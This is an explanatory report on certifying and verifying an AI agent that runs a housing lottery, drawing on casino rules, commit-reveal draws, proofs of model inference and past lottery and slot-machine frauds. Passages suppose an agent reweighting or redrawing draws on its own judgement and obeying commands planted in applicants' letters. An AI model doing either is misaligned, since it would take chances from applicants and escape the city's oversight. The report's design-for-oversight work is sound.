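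Some misleading letters contain no false statement. "Don't give up now" makes no claim about the odds, but it could still lead someone to think a win is near. The 2000 edition of GLI-11 judged a machine's displays by whether they might confuse a "reasonable player", and the laboratory could apply that idea by asking readers. The laboratory would show 200 people a letter from the agent and another 200 a plain notice, then ask both groups whether the applicant had come closer to winning than other losers. If 10 percent said yes after the plain notice and 20 percent after the agent's letter, a test at the 95 percent confidence level would detect the difference about 80 percent of the time.

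It would be simpler for the letter system to send every losing applicant a fixed notice of the official result than to let the agent choose the words. The notice would state that the applicant was not selected, that 200 of 5,000 applicants were, and that everyone had the same chance. A reviewer could approve it once. The agent could still answer questions afterwards, but those answers would need the full set of tests. If someone asked whether they had been close, the agent should explain that the draw did not rank the applicants who lost.

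## Keeping the running system the same as the certified one

A laboratory's tests of an agent's draws and letters apply only to the version it tested. If someone later changes the software, the certificate no longer describes the system in use. Casino regulators therefore tie each certificate to particular files, check that the casino is running those files, and require permission for changes. They also limit how far a machine may adjust its own behaviour, a limit that is harder to apply to an AI agent with a memory.

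### From the reviewed code to the installed program

Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI-19 Standards for Interactive Gaming Systems* (2026) requires the laboratory's compiled copy of a program to match the manufacturer's exactly. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Nevada Gaming Commission Regulation 14* (2025) requires the laboratory to attest only that the two are "materially identical". Compilers often write the date or a folder name into a program, so two copies compiled from the same code can differ slightly. Nevada's wording allows for this, but someone has to judge whether each difference is harmless.

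Under the same draft, the laboratory's report gives a fingerprint of every relevant file as it will appear after installation. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character in the file. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment, Standard 1* (2026) requires machines to use fingerprints of at least 160 bits. At 160 bits, the chance that two different programs match by accident is about 1 in 10⁴⁸.

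Two different programs are more likely to share a fingerprint by design than by accident. Nevada requires a method called SHA-1 for checks on demand, and in 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI created two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. A dishonest manufacturer could try to prepare two matching programs, submit the harmless one for certification and install the other. An outsider could not easily forge a match for a program that someone else had written.

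Nevada also requires machines to support HMAC SHA-1, which mixes a key into the calculation. An inspector who chose a new key during the inspection would almost certainly expose a pair of programs prepared in advance. But the inspector would need a genuine copy of the approved program to calculate the correct result, and manufacturers no longer have to send the Board one.

A machine must check its programs at power-up and whenever someone opens its door or resets the game. Some machines depend on a central server, which must check its own programs at least once every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days. Gaming Laboratories International sets the same 24-hour interval for online systems. The check it requires also covers settings and parts of the database, because a changed setting can alter a game as much as changed code.

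Someone who replaced a program just after one daily check and restored it before the next would pass both. Unannounced checks raise the risk of being caught. The Nevada Gaming Control Board also requires the server to log every change to a control program, with the time, the reason and the person responsible. Nobody can get administrator access to the server alone. The GLI draft adds a check that runs independently of the system's own security software, since a corrupted system might falsely report that its files were correct.

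### Permission to change a machine

The Nevada Gaming Commission defines a modification as a change to an approved machine that affects "the manner or mode of play". The definition includes any change to the control program and most changes to the theoretical hold. It excludes most changes to graphics and sound, and the replacement of one component with another that the regulator has already approved.

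For any change that does count, the manufacturer needs a laboratory's results and the Chair's written approval. The 2025 draft requires the laboratory to report any change that the manufacturer failed to mention. The Chair can order another field trial, or decide that the machine has changed so much that the manufacturer must apply for approval of a new device. An earlier Chair, Kirk Hendrick, issued a notice clarifying which new and modified machines needed a trial, but it did not waive laboratory certification, according to Vixio's *Nevada Regulator Clarifies Need For Gaming Device Field Tests*.

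The Chair can approve an urgent change orally if it is necessary to prevent cheating or a malfunction, and the manufacturer must then apply in writing within 15 days. This makes sense for machines that take bets every day, but a city that found a fault in its lottery agent could usually postpone the draw until a laboratory had tested the repair.

Nevada also controls when a casino may install an approved change. On a machine connected to a server, the casino generally cannot change the games available for immediate play until the machine has been idle, with no credits, for at least 30 seconds. No download may interrupt a game in progress. For a housing lottery, the equivalent of a game in progress would last from when the city closed the list of applicants until it sent the last letter. If an official could choose between two versions of the selection tool during that time, they could run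 both privately and use the one that picked a friend.

Gaming Laboratories International describes a more flexible option for regulators that want one, called a change management programme. The programme determines which changes to tested components need new testing, and the amount of testing depends on each change's nature, extent and potential impact. This saves work when a change has predictable effects, but it suits language models less well because a small change in wording can have a large effect, as it did when coding agents were asked for passwords.

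The rules also change. Machines that Nevada approves from 1 January 2027 must use a cryptographically secure RNG, while those approved earlier can follow older requirements. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Revisions to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (September 2026) would change other standards, including the one for systems that monitor slot machines. A certificate should therefore name the edition of the standard as well as the version of the software.

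### Odds that respond to earlier results

A machine can run exactly the approved files and still treat players differently over time if the program adjusts itself. Until February 2026, Nevada did not allow a game's probabilities or prizes to change once a player had started it. If they changed between games in the same session, the machine had to display a prominent notice. In December 2025, the Nevada Gaming Control Board proposed deleting this rule, and the regulation the Nevada Gaming Commission now publishes no longer contains it.

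Narrower rules impose some of the same limits. Every possible outcome must be available when a player starts a game with a wager, and a server may not alter how a game in progress works. A game may change its odds during a session, but the Nevada Gaming Control Board requires the game's rules to explain what changes and why. For example, the rules could state that the chance of a jackpot rises with the size of the bet. The old rule would have forbidden a game from changing its odds halfway through a play, but such a game might now comply if its rules explained the change.

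Nevada bans gaming machines from responding to their actual hold, even if the practice is disclosed. Suppose a machine has a theoretical RTP of 92 percent but pays back 98 percent of the first $100,000 wagered. If it could compensate, it might lower its RTP to 86 percent for the next $100,000. The average would return to 92 percent, but the later players would face a hold of 14 percent instead of 8. A payout audit would not expose this, because the machine would stay closer to its theoretical RTP than one that did not compensate.

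Gaming Laboratories International forbids games from adjusting their return-to-player percentage based on past payouts, though its draft allows exceptions in a game's rules. It also forbids games from discarding, delaying or replacing a random number generator's outcome because of "adaptive behavior" or the outcome's value.

An AI agent might break such a rule to make the results fairer. Suppose a district with 1,000 of the city's 5,000 applicants received 30 flats last year instead of the expected 40. An agent with a record of this might give the district's residents extra weight this year, raising their expected share to 50 flats. Each resident would then have a 5 percent chance, compared with 3.75 percent for everyone else. Many of the people who gained would not have entered the earlier draw, and new applicants from other districts would have a lower chance because of a draw they took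 no part in.

The agent could also adapt within a single lottery by repeating any draw that looked unfair. If it redrew until the district received at least 40 flats, the district would get about 44 on average. Each of its residents would then have a 4.4 percent chance of a flat, compared with 3.9 percent for other applicants, even though every draw came from a perfect RNG. A city may favour people who have lost before or who live in a certain district, but it should publish this rule before the draw so that the agent has no discretion to adjust the odds.

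### What a machine may know about the player

Nevada lets machines use facts about a player to decide which games to offer. The Nevada Gaming Commission calls such a fact an identifier and requires it to be specific, verifiable and based on objective criteria. Examples include a player's skill, spending and subscriptions. The Nevada Gaming Control Board also lists social media activity as a possible basis. The system must log each identifier it assigns, with the reason, and keep the record for at least 30 days.

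Two people at the same machine can therefore face different odds even though no game changes. Suppose a machine has two approved games, one that pays back 94 percent of wagers and one that pays back 88 percent, and it offers the better one only to frequent visitors. A newcomer who wagers $1,000 would lose $120 on average, twice as much as a frequent visitor. Nevada's wording seems to allow this.

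The GLI draft goes further by requiring a system to record any change it makes to the rules or pay table based on player attributes. It therefore provides for regulators that let facts about a player change the game itself.

Nevada's definition of an identifier does not mention AI, but it might exclude much of what AI would add. Unlike a player's number of visits, an AI model's guess that the player is lonely or about to stop playing is not a verifiable fact, even if such guesses are often correct. A casino that wanted to choose games based on these guesses would struggle to call them identifiers.

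New York's regulator is considering restrictions that would stop all its licensees, not only sports betting companies, from using AI to personalise promotions or to suggest bets and stakes, Gaming Intelligence reports. Governor Kathy Hochul said strong safeguards were needed to "keep artificial intelligence from preying on gamblers". The public could comment on the proposals until 15 May, according to Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets*.

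New York would restrict the technology, while Nevada restricts the facts that a machine can use. A ban on AI has the advantage of covering tactics nobody thought to forbid, such as a model learning to send offers when a player is most likely to accept. But a simple program without AI might do as much harm by emailing a bonus to everyone who lost $500 last week. It would be better to limit both the information a system can use and the offers it can make, whatever software it runs on.

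The housing agent could cause a similar problem without touching the draw. Suppose the city splits its 200 flats evenly between two lotteries, one with 1,000 applicants and the other with 4,000. Applicants have a 10 percent chance in the smaller lottery and a 2.5 percent chance in the larger one. If the agent told only some people about the smaller lottery, it would give them four times the chance of the others, even though both draws would pass every test. The agent should therefore show each applicant every lottery they are eligible for, and the city should log what it showed.

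### What would have to stay fixed in an AI agent

A slot machine's approved version is a set of files that an inspector can check. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on things that change as it works. The table lists what a certificate for the whole agent would have to cover.

| Part | Can the city freeze it? | What the certificate should identify |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes, if the city runs its own copy; otherwise only the provider can | A fingerprint of the model's files, or the provider's exact version name |
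| Instructions | Yes, apart from any that the provider adds | A fingerprint of the full text |
| Tools | Yes for the city's own programs, but not for outside services such as web search | The version of each tool and what the agent may do with it |
| Memory | Yes, by restoring the same starting memory before each draw | A fingerprint of the starting memory |
| Data | Only for one draw at a time | The permitted sources and format, with a fingerprint of each final list |

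If the city runs its own copy, it can fingerprint the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The city should also record the software and settings used to run the model, because the same weights can behave differently at a different temperature setting.

Freezing all of this would keep the probabilities of different answers about the same, which a laboratory needs for its test results to remain valid. The agent's answers could still vary, because the software picks tokens at random.

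Memory is the simplest part to control. An agent that remembers earlier draws can adapt to them, so the city could clear its memory before each draw. The agent would lose useful experience, such as which documents applicants often forget, but an official could add that information to its instructions and have the new version tested.

Data is more difficult. A slot machine handles a player's input only as a bet, so pressing buttons in an unusual order cannot rewrite the control program unless the program has a fault. A language model reads both its instructions and an applicant's letter as text, and may follow a command in the letter even if its instructions are frozen. The laboratory would have to test the agent with hostile letters, and could try only a small share of what applicants might write.

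### When the provider changes the model

Many cities would use a model that runs on a provider's computers. Providers often offer both a dated version of a model and a general name that switches to newer versions. An agent that uses the general name can change overnight without any action by the city.

If a slot machine's program changed in this way, its fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would not run. A city cannot fingerprint a model it can reach only over the internet. The agent would keep working and its certificate would still look valid, but the test results would be for the old model. The city should treat the certificate as suspended until the laboratory tests the new model.

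Choosing a dated version makes this less likely, but the provider might still change its safety filters, its own hidden instructions or the software that runs the model. The contract should require notice of all such changes. The provider could also attach a signed version number to each answer, but this would show only what the provider claimed to be running, so it would be weaker evidence than an independent check of the files.

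The city could look for unannounced changes by giving the agent the same test tasks every day. These tests would reveal large changes but could easily miss small ones. Suppose the certified version ignored an instruction once in 1,000 tasks and the new version did so once in 100. On 100 tasks, the new version would fail at least once about 63 percent of the time, and the old one about 10 percent of the time. Neither a day without failures nor a single failure would therefore show whether the model had changed.

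Casino law suggests that the operator should bear this risk. In Nevada, anyone who operates a machine with a significant modification that the regulator has not approved can face disciplinary action, according to Counsel Stack's *Nev. Rev. Stat. § 463.305* (2026). Under a similar rule, the city would be responsible for its provider's changes, so it would have a strong reason to insist on notice or run its own copy.

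Before submitting a machine, a manufacturer must also review any code that outside contractors wrote for it, under Nevada Gaming Commission rules. A company that built a housing agent on another firm's model could not properly review that model, because even with access to its billions of weights, nobody can yet read them and confirm what the model will do.

Providers also retire old models, which could leave the city without a certified agent shortly before a draw. Nevada's treatment of approved spare parts suggests a solution. A laboratory could test two models in advance, and the city could switch to the second if the first became unavailable.

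### Certifying only the drawing tool

Certifying only the selection tool, not the rest of the agent, would be simpler. The tool would have perhaps a few hundred lines of code, which a laboratory could read in full and identify with a fingerprint. The city could then update the agent at any time, much as a manufacturer can change a slot machine's music.

This works only if the agent cannot affect the result in any other way. The Nevada Gaming Control Board has a similar rule for games that run on a server. Outside equipment can reach the game only through a secure interface with a defined protocol or set of commands, and it cannot directly access the control programs. Limiting the housing agent to a single command to the selection tool would serve the same purpose.

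Nevada's definition of a control program covers the software that pays winners and keeps the game's records, as well as the RNG and the mapping. By the same reasoning, the certified part of the lottery should include the log and the system that sends the official letters. An agent that only answers questions could be left out of the certified part, with its answers tested separately.

The certified system should also include the eligibility check, because a rejected applicant has no chance of winning. Suppose the agent checks applications, and a model update raises its rate of wrongful rejections from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Among 5,000 eligible people, about 50 would lose their chance instead of five. Those 50 would have won two flats between them on average, and testing the selection tool would not reveal the error.

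The city could keep the agent outside the certificate by having it recommend rejections rather than make them. An official would review each recommendation, and ordinary software would build the list from the official's decisions. The official should also check a random sample of the applications the agent did not recommend rejecting. If the city wanted the agent to decide alone, the certificate would have to cover the model and everything else in the table, and each update would need new tests.

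The same applies if the agent sets the odds using its own judgement. The city could have the agent propose a weight for each applicant, but an official would need to approve and lock the weights before the draw. If the agent picked the winners itself, there would be no separate tool to certify.

For a simple draw, the city would close the list, publish its fingerprint and stop all changes to the certified software. On the day of the draw, an official and an outside observer would compare the tool's fingerprint with the one on the certificate, run the draw and check the fingerprint again. Like a slot machine, the tool should not run if the fingerprints do not match. Changing the tool would require two people, and the agent acting through an official's account could not count as one of them.

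## Letting participants verify a draw themselves

An official and an outside observer can confirm that the city's selection tool matches its certificate, but the 5,000 applicants would have to trust them. A method called commit-reveal lets applicants check the draw themselves. The organiser publishes a hash of a secret seed before the draw and the seed afterwards, so anyone can recompute the result. Altering the seed would change the hash, just as altering a slot machine's program changes its fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work out the seed from the hash.

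### How commit-reveal works

Online casinos use commit-reveal for games they advertise as "provably fair", and the Gaming Laboratories International draft of July 2026 sets rules for these games. The casino generates a server seed by a cryptographically secure method and publishes its hash before the game starts, after which it may not change the seed. The player supplies a client seed, or the player's device generates one, and the casino may not alter it. A public algorithm then combines the two seeds to produce the game's random numbers. If the casino uses one server seed for several games, the algorithm also needs a counter, such as the game number, because the same seeds would otherwise give the same result.

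After the casino reveals the server seed, the player hashes it, compares the hash with the published one, and runs the algorithm to confirm the outcome.

The client seed stops the casino from trying many server seeds in private and publishing the hash of one that makes the player lose. Keeping the server seed secret stops the player from trying client seeds until one wins. The server seed also has to be long. If it were a number from 1 to 1,000, the player could hash all 1,000 and see which one matched the published hash.

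The draft requires documentation detailed enough for an outsider to write a program that reproduces past games. This matters because a casino that ran the only checking page could program it to approve every game.

### From gambling to public decisions

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to government. It argues that publishing an agency's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that its decisions are fair.

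Publishing a lottery's code may not be enough to let participants verify the draw. Many programs take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a reviewer who runs the same program later gets different winners. Even fully published code would not confirm that the right person won, according to an article on the LSE blog site. Kroll and colleagues found this weakness in the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 visas a year. The lottery once announced wrong results because of a programming error. Some applicants suspect the government of favouritism, and winners may face reprisals from people who think they worked secretly for the United States.

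In their redesign, the State Department would publish commitments to its software and the applications. The seed would include random data from a public ceremony or outside organisations. The Department would also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. The public could then confirm, without learning who had applied, that the committed software and applications produced the announced result.

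Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, meaning that an agency announced its rules and applied them consistently. They acknowledge that it does not make the rules good. Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. For example, if the city accepted only online applications, a fully verifiable draw would still exclude people without internet access.

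### A housing draw that anyone can recompute

The city could run its lottery over five days:

1. On Monday, it closes the list and publishes the 5,000 application numbers, a hash of the list, a hash of its secret seed and the ranking program. It also announces exactly which public random value it will use, such as the first one that a named service publishes after noon on Friday.
2. On Friday, the public value appears and the city reveals its secret seed.
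3. For each applicant, the program hashes the secret seed, the public value and the application number together. It sorts the 5,000 results from lowest to highest, and the first 200 applicants get flats.

As a simplified example, suppose five people apply for two flats and the city's secret number is 8. Instead of hashing, the program adds the secret number to the public one, multiplies the sum by each application number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11. The two applicants with the lowest remainders get the flats.

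| Application number | Remainder if the public number is 6 | Remainder if the public number is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (wins) | 4 (wins) |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 (wins) |
| 4 | 1 (wins) | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 |

Once the public number appears, only one set of winners is possible, so an organiser cannot generate many results and keep the one it likes. An official or AI agent could run the program 25 times and get the same 200 names each time. Nobody could choose a secret seed on Monday to produce the winners they wanted, because the public number would not exist yet. If the city changed the seed or the list later, the hashes would no longer match. The city would need a more modern hash function than SHA-1 for this.

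Instead of names, the city could publish a hash next to each application number, made from the applicant's details and a random code that only the applicant receives. The applicant could use the code to check the entry, and the code would keep a neighbour from identifying it by guessing the details. The hash would also stop the city from giving a winning number to someone else after the draw, which Kroll and colleagues warn about.

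One side effect is that applicants can see who came 201st, so the rules should state whether the order has any use.

### Where the public value comes from

The city could roll dice in public, but a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random values at set times, is more convenient. NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder offer one for free, the Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy). NIST suggests public lotteries as one use.

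CURBy sends pairs of entangled photons to laboratories at opposite ends of a hall and measures their polarisation 250,000 times a second. Each result is random, but the two photons' results agree more closely than classical physics allows, which lets the researchers verify that the randomness is real. A program turns millions of measurements into 512 random bits. According to *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* (2025), anyone can trace how the service produced each value. Hashes link the records, so later tampering would be detectable.

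In its first 40 days, CURBy failed in 20 of its 7,454 attempts to produce a random value. The city's announcement should therefore say what happens if Friday's attempt fails, for instance that the next successful value counts. An official who could decide this on the day might be able to choose between two results.

Another free beacon, drand, divides the work among several organisations so that no single one can predict or bias the values. In 2023, it introduced a network that publishes a value every three seconds, or 28,800 a day (drand, 2023). If the city promised only that it would use "a value from Friday", an official could look for one that favoured a friend. The official would need to check about 25 values on average, which the network publishes in 75 seconds.

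The League of Entropy, the consortium behind drand, lists maintenance work only through the end of 2026 on its funding page, *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*. A city planning a draw for 2027 should check that the service will still be running and name a backup in advance.

Any beacon requires some trust. Kroll and colleagues note that some people distrusted an earlier NIST beacon because the National Security Agency had very likely put a backdoor in one of NIST's random number standards. The city's secret seed makes rigging the draw harder, because a dishonest beacon operator could not tell which value would favour a particular applicant.

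### What the check does not cover

The secret seed also creates a risk, because on Friday the city can calculate the winners before anyone else and, if it dislikes them, claim to have lost the seed. If it then held a new draw, a favoured applicant would have had two chances to win, raising the probability from 4 percent to 1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8 percent. It would not help to use the public value alone whenever the city failed to reveal its seed, because the city could still choose between two results.

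Kroll and colleagues point out that people can easily tell when an agency fails to reveal, but not why. An oversight body might assume the worst and punish the agency. The Gaming Laboratories International draft, in its rules on these schemes, sets no deadline for the reveal. A practical remedy is to give an outside auditor a copy of the seed on Monday and instruct the auditor to publish it on Friday.

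The city could also run the draw without a secret seed. Some procedures need one, such as the airport security check that Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes. Officials commit to a secret number in the morning, add the result of public dice rolls, and reveal the secret at the end of the day. Travellers cannot predict whether officers will search them, but can check the selection afterwards. Housing applicants gain nothing from learning the result early once the list has closed, so a public value from a beacon they trust is enough. Combining two independent beacons would make the draw harder to rig.

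A false list is harder to deal with. If an official added 50 invented applicants, they would win about two flats in total, which the official could give to friends. Anyone who recomputed the ranking would still get the same result as the city. Kroll and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting to detect extra entries, but consider this difficult. For a city, it might be easier to have an auditor compare a random sample of entries with real people.

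Applicants can detect missing entries, but only if enough of them check the list. Suppose the city leaves out 100 eligible people at random. If 1 percent of applicants check, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 will have checked. If 5 percent check, the chance falls to 0.6 percent. The city should therefore include each person's application number and a link to the list in its confirmation message.

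### Verification compared with a laboratory certificate

With a certificate, applicants have to trust the laboratory's review and whoever confirms that the city runs the certified version. Commit-reveal lets them check the result of the actual draw. If someone secretly replaced the selection tool and the new one chose different winners, recalculating the result would expose the change. Applicants still have to trust the hash function and the source of the public value.

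Commit-reveal also costs little compared with Nevada's $13,000 minimum deposit for reviewing a machine. Both beacons are free, and an ordinary laptop could rank 5,000 applicants in seconds. The city would mainly pay for writing the program, publishing the records and answering questions.

Most applicants could not do the calculation, and Kroll and colleagues concede that individuals are generally ill-equipped to review computerised decisions. But everyone's result comes from the same ranking, so one journalist or tenants' group could check the ranking for all 5,000 applicants.

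The laboratory is still useful because a draw can be both verifiable and unfair. In the example with remainders, suppose the sum of the two numbers is equally likely to leave any remainder from 1 to 10 when divided by 11. Applicant 2 would then win a flat in five of the ten cases, and applicant 3 in only three. Anyone could verify each draw, but few people would notice the bias in the rule. A laboratory could find the bias before the draw, and could also test the eligibility check and the letters. It is best for a laboratory to certify the program and for the public to verify each draw.

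### When a language model makes part of the decision

Recomputing a draw works because the ranking program always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Language models often give different answers to the same input, even with the same seed. Computers round the numbers in a model's calculations, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token.

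One method tolerates small differences between the provider's output and the verifier's. The verifier runs the model again with the same text and seed, and over 98 percent of the tokens match. Where they differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token was from the expected one. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model from a heavily compressed version of it. But a single token usually provides too little evidence, so the method might miss one rigged name among 200.

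Karvonen and colleagues also explain why fingerprints of a model's internal calculations cannot verify its sampling. A provider could write any text, run the model on it and obtain valid fingerprints.

An exact proof is possible if the model uses only whole numbers, which removes the rounding differences. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves a model's entire reply was computed correctly, including the random choice of each token from a seed the server did not pick. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens, generating the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. The proof file was 134.8 MiB, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core.

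The system suits only models whose weights are public, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. The whole-number version's most likely token also differed from the original model's at about 14 percent of positions. The problem of repeated draws returns too, since a server could refuse requests until it received a favorable seed. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents proofs for models that customers cannot rerun because the weights are secret. To save work, the system checks a random sample of the calculations and tokens. At the default threshold, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply without breaking the guarantee. If each winner took up one token, 99 of 200 names could be rigged. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would still allow 19 rigged names, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as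 much work. The guarantee also does not stop a provider from trying different values for its own part of the seed.

A perfect proof would confirm only that the model had sampled correctly from its learned probabilities. The model's choices could still be unfair, because those probabilities might strongly favour some applicants.

These methods also cannot prove that a model's judgement is right. Suppose the agent reads applicants' letters and proposes double weight for overcrowded families. A proof could show that a particular model, with particular instructions, gave one family only single weight, but not that the model had understood the family's letter or that the family was not overcrowded. A person would have to look at the case to check either of those.

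The city can at least stop these judgements from depending on the draw. Officials would approve the weights, tell applicants their own weight in time to appeal, and publish a commitment to the final weights on Monday. On Friday, the program would turn each applicant's hash into a number u between 0 and 1 and rank applicants by u^(1/w), highest first, where w is the applicant's weight. An applicant with double weight and a u of 0.49 would score 0.7, the same as someone with single weight and a u of 0.7. This gives the same chances as drawing winners one at a time with probability proportional to weight. If the weights would reveal private facts, such as a disability, the city could keep them secret and publish a zero-knowledge proof that the ranking used the committed weights.

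## How certified systems were cheated or failed, and what exposed them

In a long-running lottery fraud in the United States, a security expert wrote the program that picked the winning numbers and rigged some of its results. Using an outside random value in every draw would probably have prevented this. The table lists this case and eight others from casinos, lotteries and poker. It leaves out Universal's near-miss machines, because they worked as their maker intended.

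| Case | Who or what caused it | How long it lasted | Money involved | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Coin's video poker and keno machines | Insiders | More than three years, 1986 to 1989 | $10 million to $20 million in withheld jackpots | The programmer told the regulator |
| Ronald Harris, a Nevada regulator's technician | Insider | At least four months, 1994 to 1995 | A $9,000 jackpot and an attempt to win $100,000 | A prize claim in New Jersey and the regulator's laboratory manager |
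| UltimateBet online poker | Insiders | Four and a half years, 2003 to 2007 | More than $22 million repaid to players | Players |
| Absolute Poker online poker | Insiders | About six weeks, 2007 | $500,000 fine | Players |
| GameTech electronic bingo | Insider | Unknown; found in 2002 | Unknown | A tip, then undercover agents |
| Eddie Tipton's lottery draws | Insider | Six years, 2005 to 2011 | $2.2 million restitution order; a $16.5 million prize went unpaid | A suspicious prize claim, then a tip |
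| Game King video poker | Honest mistake by the manufacturer | Almost seven years, though players used it for only four months | About $1 million | Casino surveillance |
| Aristocrat Mark VI slot machines | Outside attackers | Several years, to 2014 | About $100,000 a trip | Unusual payouts and surveillance |
| Altered card shufflers in illegal poker games | Game organisers and accomplices, according to prosecutors | From 2019 | At least $7 million | A federal investigation |

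### Insiders who built, ran or inspected the games

American Coin placed gambling machines in bars and other businesses around Las Vegas. Burbank writes in *License To Steal* that the company's programmer, Larry Volk, altered the software in at least 500 of its 1,106 machines. The altered machines withheld some jackpots from players who bet the maximum. Other accounts give smaller numbers, and the Las Vegas Sun's *Accomplice in slaying of slot programmer* mentions an allegation of 300 machines.

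The company had been licensed since 1983 to make machines as well as operate them, so the same people could change a program, install it and collect the money. In 1989, Volk told Nevada Gaming Control Board agents that two of the three owners had ordered the changes. The owners lost their licences and paid $1 million in fines. A gunman murdered Volk in October 1990, and prosecutors dropped the planned criminal charges because they could not prove them without him. Because of the case, the Board later ordered tests of all 145,000 machines in the state.

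Ronald Harris worked for the Board itself. According to a WIRED article republished by the NIGC, the federal agency that oversees tribal gambling, he modified his testing equipment to secretly reprogram the machines he was auditing. The Las Vegas Sun's *Defendant in slot cheating ring gets probation* reported that an associate then collected a $9,000 jackpot at a Reno casino in September 1994.

In January 1995, New Jersey charged Harris and an accomplice with using confidential software information to try to win $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City. The charges appear in *Reid E. McNeal*, the state's record of barring the accomplice from casinos. The Las Vegas Sun's *Ex control board lab boss open up file of Del Papa* credits Rex Carlson, the manager of the Board's laboratory, with uncovering the slot cheating in Nevada. Nobody had effectively checked the equipment Harris used for his inspections.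 He pleaded guilty in 1996 and received a seven-year sentence.

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which helps run lotteries in about three dozen states. He also wrote the program that selected the winning numbers for several games. In 2017, he admitted tampering with random number generators so that accomplices could claim jackpots in Colorado, Oklahoma, Wisconsin and Kansas, The Gazette reported.

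Investigators found Tipton through a prize that the lottery never paid. According to the Iowa Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton* (FindLaw), someone bought a ticket in Des Moines in December 2010 that won $16.5 million. Almost a year later, a Canadian man claimed the prize but described the purchase incorrectly. A lawyer then presented the ticket on behalf of a trust, just over an hour before the deadline. The lottery refused to pay, and the trust withdrew its claim without revealing who had bought the ticket. Investigators released a recording of the buyer in October 2014, and six days later an employee of Maine's lottery identified Tipton.

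By then, some important evidence no longer existed. Staff had routinely wiped both computers used for the 2010 draws. The draw-room camera had recorded only about one second per minute on a day when Tipton worked on those computers. But investigators recovered a number generator linked to another jackpot and reproduced the winning numbers with it, according to the ABA Journal. They also found that six jackpots linked to Tipton all came from draws on 23 November or 29 December. If the dates had been spread randomly over the year, the chance of all six falling on just two dates would be less than 1 in 500 million. No single state could easily have seen this pattern, because different people had claimed the prizes in different states.

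A jury convicted Tipton in 2015. The Iowa Supreme Court overturned the verdict two years later after finding that the time limit had expired on one charge (Hanson, 2017, *Court says verdict in Iowa lottery rigging case was flawed*). Tipton then pleaded guilty under a multistate agreement, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years. He has since left prison on parole and now says he is innocent, according to GGB News' *Convicted Lottery Scammer Tipton Out on Parole*.

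At two online poker sites, insiders cheated with accounts that let them see other players' cards. Testing the random number generator would not have revealed this, because the game was unfair even if the deal was perfectly random. The Kahnawake Gaming Commission, a regulator in Canada, had licensed both sites. It found that the cheating at UltimateBet lasted from June 2003 to December 2007, Gaming Intelligence reported. Members of an online poker community discovered it, according to Swoboda (2008).

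Players also did much of the investigating at Absolute Poker, as HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* describes. Absolute Poker made the investigation harder by deleting important game logs, and it failed to report the cheating within 24 hours of discovering it, according to Computerworld's *Online poker cheating demonstrates insider risk*. The regulator fined Absolute Poker $500,000 and ordered two years of random audits. It also fined UltimateBet's owner $1.5 million and required new security measures, but let UltimateBet keep its licence, although an outside investigator had recommended suspending or closing the site.

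In a smaller case in 2002, a GameTech programmer allegedly built a flaw into the company's bingo software that let him play more cards than he had paid for. The Board received a tip and sent agents to watch him play, the Daily Racing Form reported. Regulators quickly took more than 3,000 handheld bingo devices out of service, but returned them after finding that only 282 fixed units could have been altered.

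### An honest mistake and two attacks with technology

In September 2002, the manufacturer IGT released new software for Game King, a popular video poker machine, with errors that sometimes let a player collect a past win again at a higher rate. According to the WIRED article, the errors "evaded laboratory testing and source code review" and spread into 99 programs on thousands of machines worldwide. As far as anyone knows, nobody noticed them until a player in Las Vegas found them by accident in April 2009.

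The player and a friend together won about $1 million. The Fremont casino noticed within weeks that four of its machines, which usually earned $14,500 a month, had lost $75,000 in May. A manager suspected an optional feature and turned it off. That happened to stop the problem there, but the fault remained in other casinos. On 3 July, the surveillance director at another casino saw the player win seven jackpots in an hour and a half, the last with the same cards as the one before. The casino had him arrested.

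An engineer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board reproduced the fault within days, and IGT told casinos to disable the feature while it prepared new software. But a casino in Pennsylvania kept paying the friend until 31 August. Prosecutors dropped all federal charges against both men, and the last were dismissed in November 2013, according to TribLive's *How 2 video-poker players hit casinos for $500,000-plus*.

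Outside attackers worked out how to predict the random number generator in the Aristocrat Mark VI, an older slot machine, and sent people to play at the right moments. Four men faced federal charges over a scheme against at least ten casinos in Missouri, California and Illinois (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Missouri, *Four Russian Nationals Indicted On Fraud Charges*). Three pleaded guilty and received two-year sentences.

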